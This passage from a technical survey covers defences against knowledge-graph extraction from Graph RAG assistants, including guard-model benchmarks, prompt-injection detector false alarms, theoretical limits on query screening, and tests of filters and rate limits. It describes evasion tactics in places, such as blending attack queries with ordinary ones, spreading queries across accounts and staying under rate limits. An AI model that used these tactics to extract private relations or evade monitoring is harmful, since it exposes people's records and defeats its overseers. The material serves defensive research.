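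The text experiments also give only partial support for a trade-off. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced their ordinary questions with blunt requests for all the details on a subject. On the Harry Potter data, the system answered 16% of the blunt requests and 94% of the ordinary questions, but the answers to the blunt requests were closer to the original wording, with an overlap of 0.40 compared with 0.27. On the medical data, the overlap was 0.20 for both.

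Qi and colleagues found a much larger difference in copying. In tests on Chinese and Vietnamese medical data, ordinary questions scored 0.2 and 2.0 out of 100 for reproducing the retrieved text, while DGEA scored 53 and 99. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. For overt attacks, Qi and colleagues compare each section of the reply with one document and average the results. For ordinary questions, they compare the whole reply with all the documents joined together, and their published formula divides that single score by the number of documents. An ordinary answer would score low even if it accurately conveyed everything the attacker wanted to know.

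The protection this trade-off gives an owner depends on what the attacker wants. A rival company that wants to load the owner's graph into its own software needs thousands of correctly labelled relations. If a screen forced it to use ordinary questions, copying the graph might be too slow and the copy too inaccurate to be worthwhile. But an attacker who wants to know which payments Dana Reyes approves needs only one answer, and a screen that lets her colleagues ask for it will let the attacker ask too.

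Task-reframed queries recovered much of a neighbourhood even with Song and colleagues' screens in place, so they seem to offer the attacker a compromise. An attacker who can get that much past a screen has little reason to switch to ordinary questions. If better screens blocked task-reframed queries, the yield from ordinary questions would matter much more, but existing estimates differ too much to predict it. A useful experiment would choose the same entities in the same order on a private graph, vary only how directly each query asks for structure, and record the relations recovered and the share of queries a screen blocks.

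## Benchmarks of guardrail models with custom policies

The makers of generic filters cannot know which records a company keeps private, but the company can describe those records in a policy for a guard model, a classifier that checks messages against written rules. Several groups have tested how well guard models follow rules they were not trained on.

None of these benchmarks measures knowledge-graph extraction. They contain no private graph and do not count leaked relations. They test a skill that a guardrail model would need to enforce any written policy against extraction, so poor results suggest that this kind of screening may work poorly, but good results would not show that it works.

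### How a guard model applies a written policy

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) defines a guard as a model that receives a message x and a policy P = {p₁, …, p_K} of K rules. The guard returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and, for an unsafe message, the numbers of the rules that x violates. Some guards also write out their reasoning, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes for anyone to download.

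OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier with fixed categories never receives a policy. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. To protect its approval records, a company would have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier, whereas with a policy-following guard it would only have to edit a sentence in the policy. Song and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini judge also followed a written policy, and a denied topic in Bedrock is a shorter form of one.

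Reasoning takes time and computing power, and safety reasoning has used up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute in some launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on a sensitive subject and sends only those to the reasoning model. This would help a Graph RAG provider little, because almost every question to the assistant is about relations.

Other developers have tried to make the guard faster. The model card *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a guard for custom policies that can run with reasoning switched off. Li and colleagues compressed the reasoning into ten internal tokens that the model never writes out. Their guard ran about 11 times faster than a reasoning model of the same size. It averaged 84.5% accuracy, but it had been trained on part of the benchmarks' training data.

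### Accuracy on unfamiliar rules

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the guard applied several policies at once and had to get every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of messages and the smaller one for 43.6%. The general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the larger model's untuned version scored 32.5%. These figures are hard to interpret because the report does not give the number of policies. For example, a guard that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score 48%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat the gpt-oss-safeguard models.

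*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a test set of 543 conversations between a user and a company's assistant. Each conversation comes with a policy of typically ten rules, none of which appears in the training data, and the guard must decide whether the assistant broke any of them. The paper's 8-billion-parameter guard, DynaGuard-8B, scored an F1 of 73.1 with written reasoning and 72.5 without it. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1. Meta's Llama Guard 3 accepts custom rules in its prompt format but applied these poorly, scoring 13.1 when Hoover and colleagues added the policy to its instructions as an extra hazard category.

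GPT-4o-mini is the only model tested on both DynaBench and extraction queries. It scored within three points of the specialised guard on DynaBench, but when Song and colleagues used it as a judge, it blocked only 19.4% of GRASP's queries. The two tests used different instructions, and the guard's input in DynaBench also includes the assistant's replies. Still, a good DynaBench score does not imply a high block rate for extraction queries.

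One DynaBench policy forbids a gym's assistant to reveal members' appointment times. The assistant refuses a direct question, but then offers the user different booking slots depending on another member's schedule, which reveals the schedule. The correct label is a violation, and a guardrail model must combine several turns to reach it. DynaGuard-8B was wrong on 61% of the cases that tested rules with several clauses and 53% of those that required counting. Enforcing a limit on bulk disclosure, such as a maximum number of relations per person, would require both counting and applying a rule with several clauses.

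### Exceptions and unfamiliar wording

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger test from 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy and intellectual property. Each conversation comes with three policies, and the guard must list exactly which rules the conversation violates. The simplest policy has about 16 independent rules. The next has about 29, including exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The hardest expresses similar rules in invented terms, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

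| Guard | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

An exact match on 16 rules is a strict standard. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 52% of cases. With 29 rules, that falls to 31%, so the longer list alone could explain most of GPT-5.5's drop between the first two columns. A company with only a few rules should get better results than these scores suggest, and newer models may score higher.

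The same reasoning does not explain gpt-oss-safeguard's low score on the longer policy. Its 38.6% on the shorter policy implies about 94% accuracy per rule, which would give roughly 17% on the longer one, but it scored 2.0%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model one rule at a time, along with the other rules that affect that rule, its score rose to 42.3%. The model could apply most rules but had trouble finding and combining them in a long policy.

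Many mistakes on independent rules came from matching keywords. Models flagged a forbidden statement even when the speaker was denying it or quoting someone else. A common mistake with exceptions was to apply one because a phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed the condition did not hold. Under a policy that bans bulk requests except for audits, a model could make the same mistake whenever a query mentions an audit.

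DynaGuard-8B's sharp drop in score suggests that the "unseen rules" in DynaBench were still similar in style to the rules it was trained on. As further evidence, *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to a guard model's training raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with similar policies, but barely improved its score on DynaBench.

Li and colleagues tested whether guardrail models use the policy they are given. They took messages that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, which made "safe" the correct answer. The verdict of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed 64% of the time, or 82% with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B's verdict changed only 36% of the time, and its accuracy on another dataset fell from 82% to 74% when the rules were reordered. It apparently classified many messages by general patterns of unsafe content instead of the policy. A company can test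 its own policy the same way, by deleting a rule and checking whether the guardrail model stops enforcing it.

### Requests to a company's assistant

*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) provides the closest benchmark to query screening. It contains 225 user requests to a technology company's assistant, and the guard judges each one before the assistant receives it. Nine policies cover the privacy of internal data, prompt injection, exposure of the guardrails and access to protected destinations. Just over half the requests comply, but many of those were written to resemble violations. For instance, one policy forbids asking for temporary session files, and a compliant user asks to store working files temporarily.

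The best accuracy was 55.1%, but a blocked violation counts as correct only if the guard also identifies the right policy. A query screen only needs to block the violation, so the table also gives the block and false-positive rates implied by the published results.

| Guard and method | Violations blocked | Compliant requests flagged | Published accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B, all policies at once | 92% | 46% | 55.1% |
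| Llama 3.3 70B, one policy at a time, reworded | 70% | 31% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one policy at a time, reworded | 30% | 19% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, weighing arguments for and against | 6% | 2% | 53.3% |

The Gemma model allowed nearly every request and still tied for second-best accuracy, because most requests were compliant. gpt-oss-120B was much better at catching violations, but it would have blocked almost half of the compliant requests. Those requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms. They better represent requests like an auditor's.

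Cisneros-Velarde applied every policy to every user, so the guards in this test had no information about who was asking. Cisneros-Velarde notes that real organisations often vary policies by the user's privileges.

### Why harmless queries trigger false alarms

Researchers have studied false alarms most closely in prompt-attack detectors. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, collected 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". They found these words by ranking vocabulary by frequency in a set of harmless prompts and a set of attacks, and calculating

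Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b(w) is the word's rank in the harmless set and R_m(w) its rank in the attacks. Rank 1 is the most frequent word, so a large positive difference marks a word typical of attacks. The table shows how often each detector flagged the harmless prompts and how often it caught attacks in two other datasets.

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
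| Prompt Guard (Meta, first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The usual explanation is shortcut learning. If "ignore" appears in many attacks but few harmless prompts in the training data, a detector can reduce its training errors by reacting to the word, and it gains little from learning what the user wants to ignore. Li and Liu found that ProtectAI v2 gave most of its attention weight to "ignore" in a harmless question about ignoring a code warning. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) identifies a text's position and topic as two further shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* points out that tests on held-out data can miss such shortcuts.

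To correct the problem, Li and Liu ran each token in the vocabulary through their detector separately. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged words and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on the harmless prompts fell from 36% to 13%, and the detector caught slightly more attacks. The detector took about 15 milliseconds per message, compared with nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o at the time.

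This kind of repair may not carry over to real users' prompts. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and related subjects. DistilBERT, the type of model Song and colleagues trained as a screen, had an F1 of 98 on the ordinary test but flagged 47% of these prompts. DeBERTa, a larger text classifier, flagged 38%. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but many false alarms remained on prompts from public collections.

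Raising the threshold did not solve the problem either. In one training run, DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless prompts an attack score of at least 0.9. With F1 kept at 95 or above, its lowest average false-positive rate on the public prompts was 23%. A simple keyword list caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of the full harmless set, which shows that much of the difficulty comes from vocabulary. Shire and Kim present shortcut learning as a hypothesis because they did not examine the detectors' internal workings.

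Current guard models react less to such words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false alarm rates on Li and Liu's harmless prompts. Granite's rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, produced no false alarms. These trigger words come from prompt attacks. The equivalent for extraction would be words such as "all" and "relationships", which auditors use every day, and these benchmarks did not test them.

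A low false-positive rate on one kind of text is also weak evidence of a low rate on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 30% and 67% of harmless outputs from software tools in two benchmarks. A company that uses a detector on both queries and retrieved graph records should test it on both.

### A sample policy for a Graph RAG assistant

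OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, definite wording, clear priorities between rules and a route to human review. The short policy below uses that structure for the assistant that Dana Reyes's colleagues use, and the three requests after it could serve as its examples.

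> **Instructions.** Label the query "allow", "block" or "review", and name the rule that decides it. **Definitions.** A relation is a recorded link between people, teams, suppliers or systems, such as "reports to" or "approves". The user record comes from company systems and gives the user's department and current assignments. Do not rely on the query for these facts. **Allow.** A1: The query asks for one type of relation about one person, team or supplier. A2: The query asks for more, and a current assignment requires all of it. **Block.** B1: The query asks about approvals, and the user is not in finance or audit. B2: The query asks for more than A1 permits, and no current assignment requires any of it. **Review.** R1: A current assignment requires only part of what the query asks for. **Priority.** A2 overrides B1. B1 overrides A1 and R1.

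| Legitimate request | What the query shows | What the guard needs to know | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A finance analyst asks who can approve payments to Northgate, and says to ignore anyone who has left | One type of relation, one supplier | The user's department | Allow (A1) |
| An audit analyst asks who approves Northgate's payments, who manages them and which other suppliers they approve | Several types of relation, many people | Whether the audit covers the other suppliers | Allow (A2) if it does, review (R1) if not |
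| An operations analyst asks which approvals, systems and suppliers Reyes handles, to plan her replacement | Most of one person's relations | Whether the user is responsible for the handover | Allow (A2) if so, block (B1) if not |

The finance analyst's request is easy to classify under this policy, but the word "ignore" could trigger a prompt-attack filter running alongside it. If a marketing contractor sent the same words, the correct label would be "block". The guard can't distinguish these two cases without the user record, however well it interprets the query.

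The auditor's request may be only partly permitted. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tests chatbots on such requests, where several company policies apply and a good answer gives the allowed part and withholds the rest. A query screen, however, can only pass the whole request, block it or send it to a person.

The request about Reyes's replacement covers most of her one-hop subgraph, and a thief could give the same reason for it. The label depends on the company's record of an assignment, so it will be wrong if a manager forgot to enter the handover.

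A company could have the guard identify only which relations a query seeks and about whom, and let ordinary software apply the rules that depend on the user, as with separate Bedrock guardrails for contractors and finance staff. gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher when it judged one rule at a time, which suggests that this approach would be more reliable than giving the guard the whole policy, though no one has tested it on extraction.

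Rule A1 still allows a user to collect a person's relations one type at a time. Preventing this would require adding earlier queries to the user record, and software would be better than a guard model at counting them.

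## Theoretical limits on reading intent from a query

A developer could fix the causes of many of the failures described so far, such as too few training examples, vague instructions or a policy too long for the guard to apply. Other failures would remain even if the screen understood every query perfectly, because they depend on who is allowed to ask, what separate answers reveal together, and how far attackers' queries differ from everyone else's. Some of these limits are theorems that hold for any query screen, while others come from work on databases that return numbers and apply to language-model answers only by analogy.

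### The same question from two users

However capable it is, a screen that receives only the text of a query can't reliably enforce a policy that depends on who is asking. If a finance analyst and a marketing contractor ask the same question about Dana Reyes's approvals, the screen must allow both or block both, even if the company lets only the analyst know the answer. If it decides partly at random, it blocks each with the same probability.

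In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about assistants that draft email replies. A request for a project's revenue may come from the user's manager or from an outsider, and the wording may not reveal which. They conclude that before the model sees a record, software should check that everyone who will receive the answer is allowed to read that record. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) likewise bases the decision on the user's permissions and the knowledge the query calls for.

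A company that records permissions can supply the missing fact. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations for the same query form clearly separate clusters under different permission scopes. In a graph, the check must also cover the neighbours of the entity named in the question, because retrieval follows edges to them. Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks authorisation at each step.

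Permissions do not prevent every extraction, because an attacker with a valid login may be entitled to see each relation. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, therefore treats blocking unauthorised retrieval and limiting what answers disclose as separate outcomes. Only 21 of the papers mainly measure disclosure or reconstruction of content.

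### Harmless answers that add up

In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which regulate what data a user may read, from inference controls, which stop users from deducing confidential facts from a series of queries. In the 1970s, researchers studied inference in statistical databases, which report counts and totals for groups but keep individual records secret.

One safeguard was to refuse any query that matched too few records. In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed how easily users could get around it. Their example is a database of 12 people at an invented college, which answers only queries that match between two and ten people. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so the database refuses a direct query for her salary. But it answers these two:

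| Query | People matched | Total salaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Neither query asks about Dodd alone, and someone studying pay might have good reason to send either.

The second query is a tracker, a permitted query that helps to calculate a forbidden answer. This one works only for Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also describe a general tracker, which works for anyone in the database. With n records and a minimum group size of k, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people will do. Here, the group of all men works:

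Dodd's salary = total(Dodd and all men) + total(all women) − total(everyone)

= $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

The database would refuse a query about everyone, but an attacker can get that total by adding the totals for men and women. Denning and colleagues call a group that can be used to work out the answer to any refused query a general tracker. Suppose a database has n records and each query must match at least k of them. They proved that a general tracker exists whenever n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes, as they do in almost any useful database. They warn that a much larger minimum could make the database useless without making it secure.

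These theorems concern exact totals, so they are only an analogy for Graph RAG. A language model may leave facts out or get them wrong, which makes inference harder. But the attacker often does not need to subtract anything, because each answer contains the relations themselves. Someone who asks about Reyes's manager, then her systems and then her approvals only has to keep the answers. Preventing exact copying does not stop this. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a filter eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens, but an attacker with three adaptive queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using Qwen3-8B.

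*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) pointed out that even sophisticated access controls had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Query auditing adds that history by logging the system's answers. Before giving a new answer, the system checks whether it would reveal a protected value when combined with the earlier ones. In Dodd's case, it would give the total for all women and refuse the second query. When the answers are totals, each one is a linear equation, and the system checks whether the equations determine any one person's salary.

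An auditor's refusals depend on the order of the queries. If someone had asked for the second total first, the auditor would have had to refuse the total for all women. If the auditor keeps a separate log for each user, two users can each ask for one total and compare the answers. It also cannot account for what a user has learned elsewhere, such as the other four women's salaries. An auditor for a knowledge graph could count the relations disclosed about each person, but it would have to recognise a relation even when the model paraphrased it.

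### Reconstruction from inexact answers

Adding errors to the answers would make simple subtraction unreliable, but Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors are not enough to protect the data. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database of n people, each with a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker knows everything else about them and asks how many people in various groups have the disease. Each answer is wrong by at most e.

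If the attacker asks about every possible group and each answer is off by at most e, any list of diagnoses that fits all the answers will be wrong about at most 4e people. Suppose a list were wrong about more. Then more than 2e of its mistakes would be of the same kind, such as healthy people listed as ill. For the group made up of just those people, the list's count would differ from the true count by more than 2e. But both counts must be within e of the answer given, so they can't differ by more than 2e. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 50, the attacker would get at least 800 diagnoses right.

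A database of n people has 2ⁿ possible groups, so nobody could carry out this attack on 1,000 people. Dinur and Nissim's second theorem describes a practical version that needs only a number of random groups proportional to n, provided that the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. The number of wrong diagnoses is then at most proportional to e². Larger errors defeat this attack but do not guarantee privacy. For example, a system that answered from a random half of the records would prevent full reconstruction but could still expose everyone in that half.

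This too is an analogy for Graph RAG. The proofs require numerical answers, most of them with errors below a known limit, and prose written from a few retrieved records doesn't provide that. The idea that carries over is that a system can't give accurate answers to unlimited questions and still keep its records secret.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures leakage from a language model's answers by how much they are expected to raise an attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. It proves that if one answer can leak at most ε, then k answers can leak at most kε, plus a correction for any dependence between them. A defender can guarantee this upper bound, but it does not predict how much an attacker will learn.

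One way to enforce the ceiling is to return the real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise. Suppose an unrestricted answer could leak up to 2 units, the company will tolerate 1 unit over ten queries, and the correction is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.1 units, so t = 0.1/2 = 5%, and a legitimate user would get a real answer to about one query in twenty. A subtler method could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee limits what it can tell users, such as auditors, who want the same facts as the attacker. The guarantee must also cover the worst possible queries, and it would be very hard to calculate how much those could leak from a real assistant.

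### How far attackers' queries differ from users'

The statistical limit holds for every detector. Let A(E) be the probability that an attacker's query belongs to some set of queries E, and U(E) the same probability for a legitimate user. The total variation distance between the two is the largest gap that any set can produce:

TV(A, U) = max over E of |A(E) − U(E)|.

It is 0 if attackers and users send the same queries equally often, and 1 if their queries never overlap. Suppose the two groups send these kinds of query:

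| Query asks for | Legitimate users | Attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One relation | 80% | 40% |
| Several relations | 15% | 30% |
| A whole neighbourhood | 5% | 30% |

The last two kinds together account for 60% of attackers' queries and 20% of users', so the distance is 0.40.

A detector flags some set of queries F. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack queries in F, or A(F), and its false-positive rate (FPR) is U(F). Therefore

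TPR − FPR = A(F) − U(F) ≤ TV(A, U).

A detector that decides partly at random averages over several such sets, so it cannot do better than the best of them. The bound does not depend on how the detector works, so it would also apply to an LLM judge far better than any that exists today.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this distance to study detectors of AI-written text. They suggest that reliable detection of AI plagiarism might mean catching over 90% of cases with a false-positive rate below 1%, which requires a distance of more than 0.89. They also derived a bound on AUC, which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives as

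AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

This formula also gives the smallest distance consistent with a test result. The sequence detector in *Silent Leaks* had an AUC of 0.76 on ordinary questions. Ignoring sampling error, the distance between the attacker's query sequences and the users' conversations was therefore at least 0.31, so even these questions were not a perfect imitation. A detector's failure does not show that the distance is small, because a better detector may exist.

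A large distance can also hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose auditors send 1% of legitimate queries, theirs look exactly like attackers' queries, and no other legitimate queries do. The distance is then 0.99, and a screen could catch every attack with a false-positive rate of 1%, but it would block every auditor's request. More information about the user, such as a record of audit assignments, can increase the distance but cannot reduce it, because a detector can ignore that information.

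### Evidence over many queries

Even a small difference between two sources becomes easier to detect with more samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two sources differ at all, the distance between their distributions over n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The best detector calculates how many times more likely one source is than the other to produce each sample, then multiplies these ratios. A company can only approximate this detector because it doesn't know how likely an attacker is to send each query.

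Suppose that queries are independent, and that 30% of an attacker's queries ask for a new relation about someone the attacker has already asked about, compared with 10% of a legitimate user's. The table shows how well a detector could tell attackers from legitimate users by counting such queries.

| What the detector sees | Rule | Attackers flagged | Users flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 query | Flag 1 | 30% | 10% |
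| 50 queries from one account | Flag 10 or more | 96% | 2.5% |
| 900 queries, one in five part of the attack | Flag 108 or more | 96% | 3% |
| 5 queries from each of ten accounts | Flag 3 or more | 16% of accounts | 0.9% |

In the third row, the attacker mixes attack queries with imitations of legitimate ones. If a share s of the queries belong to the attack, the distance for a single query falls to s times its former value, here from 0.20 to 0.04. The detector then needs about 900 queries instead of 50 to reach similar accuracy, and by then the attacker has sent 180 attack queries. In the fourth row, the attacker splits the original 50 queries across ten accounts. The detector would probably flag one or two accounts, leaving the attacker with the rest unless the company could link them.

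Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, analyses both tactics for a different threat, in which an attacker uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy. An attacker who blends in can send more useful queries than ordinary users would, but the surplus grows only with the square root of all queries sent. With Khilar's figures, ordinary users would send roughly 290 useful queries among nearly 20,000, and the attacker could send about 51 more. Differing only slightly from ordinary users therefore delays detection but does not prevent it.

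Detection becomes impossible in practice if legitimate groups behave just like the attackers. Khilar proves that if such a group appears in a given week with probability π, a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α catches the attack with probability at most α/π. For example, if an audit team does such work one week in five and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch at most 5% of attacks that look the same as the audit. The theorem would apply to a Graph RAG service if its assumptions held, but the figure of 51 comes from chat logs and is only an analogy.

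The table also assumes that queries are independent, which is unrealistic. An auditor may send 50 similar queries in a row, and a longer history would make the detector more confident that the auditor is an attacker. Evidence may also arrive too late to protect one person. In Song and colleagues' test, three queries per target recovered 58% of the relations, whereas the detector in the second row needs 50 queries. Accumulated evidence is therefore more useful against someone copying a large part of the graph.

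### Rare attackers and false alarms

Attackers are presumably a tiny fraction of users, so even a modest false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 24% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate, as the sequence detector in *Silent Leaks* did against ordinary questions. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are legitimate:

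- real alarms: 100 × 0.24 = 24
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.10 = 9,990

Only 24 of the 10,014 alarms are real, or about one in 400. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.24/0.10 = 2.4, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so an attack is still unlikely after an alarm.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in systems that watch computer networks for break-ins and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits their usefulness. In Axelsson's example, if one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

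Lowering the false-positive rate therefore helps more than catching more attacks. In the example above, if a detector caught every attack but kept the 10% false-positive rate, only about 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. If it caught 24% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about 70% of its alarms would be real. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless.

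### What the limits leave open

These limits don't rule out better screens for today's task-reframed queries, which include record-handling instructions that few ordinary questions contain. Song and colleagues' classifier blocked 25.9% of GRASP's queries. If its perfect validation score held for ordinary questions in general, the distance between those questions and GRASP's queries would be at least 0.26. It could be close to 1, which would make a much better screen possible. Legitimate requests for many relations are harder to distinguish from GRASP's queries, and nobody has measured the distance between them.

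Attackers can reduce the distance between their queries and users' queries by imitating users more closely, but they may gain less from the attack. In Khilar's experiments, attacks that evaded every detector gained at most 42% as much as an easily detected one. That result comes from one small model on one mathematics test, so it is weak evidence of how much of a graph a careful imitator could recover.

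A screen can be useful even when the distance is small. If 5% of attack queries contained something that no legitimate user ever wrote, and the rest were indistinguishable from legitimate queries, the distance would be 0.05. A screen could catch at most that 5% without flagging legitimate queries, but every alarm would be correct, and a company could suspend the account that sent the query.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a broader result: under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the faster filter does not. They concede that such a model may be contrived. The theorem rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model,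 but GRASP's instructions are not hidden in a puzzle and are in plain language that a screen can read.

Some defences can work even when screening cannot. *Model Privacy* (2025) studies the theft of predictive models and assumes that attackers and legitimate users send queries from the same distribution, so no query screen could separate them. The paper finds that an owner can still hinder theft by slightly altering the answers, with little loss to ordinary users. Its theorems concern numerical predictions, where a small error may do no harm. A graph relation such as "reports to" cannot be slightly wrong, so it is harder to alter a graph's answers without misleading the people who rely on them.

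## Tests and field reports of controls beyond the single query

A control placed after retrieval can use the selected records, and a control on the user's account can use earlier queries. Song and colleagues tested both kinds against GRASP, with the same Enron graph and answering model (GPT-4o-mini) as in their tests of the four query screens.

| Control | What it does | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
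| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 63.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Similarity filter | Drops retrieved records only weakly related to the query | 45.9 | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| Personal-data masking | Hides names and account details in retrieved records | 41.3 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| Rate and repetition limits | Block queries that arrive too fast or repeat each other | 63.9 | 66.5 | 65.2 |

Bedrock Guardrails, the strictest query screen, left an F1 of 47.1. Both filters did four to seven points better, but that lead was measured on 50 targets from one graph and might not hold on another.

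### Filtering and masking retrieved records

The similarity filter compares the embedding of the query, q, with the embedding of each retrieved record, r:

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖).

The score is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. The filter removes every record that scores below a fixed threshold. If a colleague asks who Dana Reyes reports to, the record naming her manager should score higher than a record of a meeting she attended, so the filter can remove the meeting record and keep the one that answers the question.

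Song and colleagues tuned both filters so that the score for ordinary answers fell by less than 7%. A higher threshold would reduce leakage, but Liu and colleagues found that high settings left the model with almost nothing to answer from. A provider can also retrieve fewer records. When Song and colleagues varied the number of relations retrieved per query, the attack's recall rose most between five and ten and more slowly after that. Cutting the number from ten to five would therefore withhold many relations from an attacker, but Song and colleagues did not report how it would affect ordinary answers.

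The masking filter replaces each surname, full name, email address, username and account name in the retrieved records with the name of its field. "Dana Reyes reports to Tom Hale" would reach the model as "FULLNAME reports to FULLNAME". Masking at this stage does not interfere with retrieval, because the retriever has already used the real names to find the record, but it prevents the assistant from telling any user who Reyes's manager is.

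A fall of up to 7% in average answer quality could mean that every answer became slightly worse, or that about one answer in fourteen became useless while the rest stayed the same. The test questions came from individual emails, and Song and colleagues don't say how many had a person's name as the answer. A company whose staff mostly ask who does what should expect a much larger drop.

The attack still recovered about 40% of the relations with masking on. Some of these presumably linked companies, projects and other entities that the filter does not cover, and the filter may also have missed some names. On a medical graph, masking the same five types would leave diagnoses and drugs unmasked, and an attacker who had asked about one patient could often guess whose they were. Song and colleagues tested masking only on the emails.

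### Rate and repetition limits

The rate limit allowed each user ten queries a minute. Song and colleagues consider this strict, since production services often allow far more. The repetition rule compared the sets of words in two queries, A and B, using their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

One control blocked a query if its Jaccard similarity to another query in a window of five exceeded 0.8. "Who does Dana Reyes report to?" and "Who does Tom Hale report to?" share four of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5 and both would pass.

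GRASP's F1 fell by only 0.9 points, the same drop as with the Moderation API, which blocked nothing. The attacker stayed within the rate limit and mixed ordinary questions in with the extraction queries. Each answer remains useful however long the attacker waits for the next one, so rate limits slow an attack without reducing what it can eventually collect.

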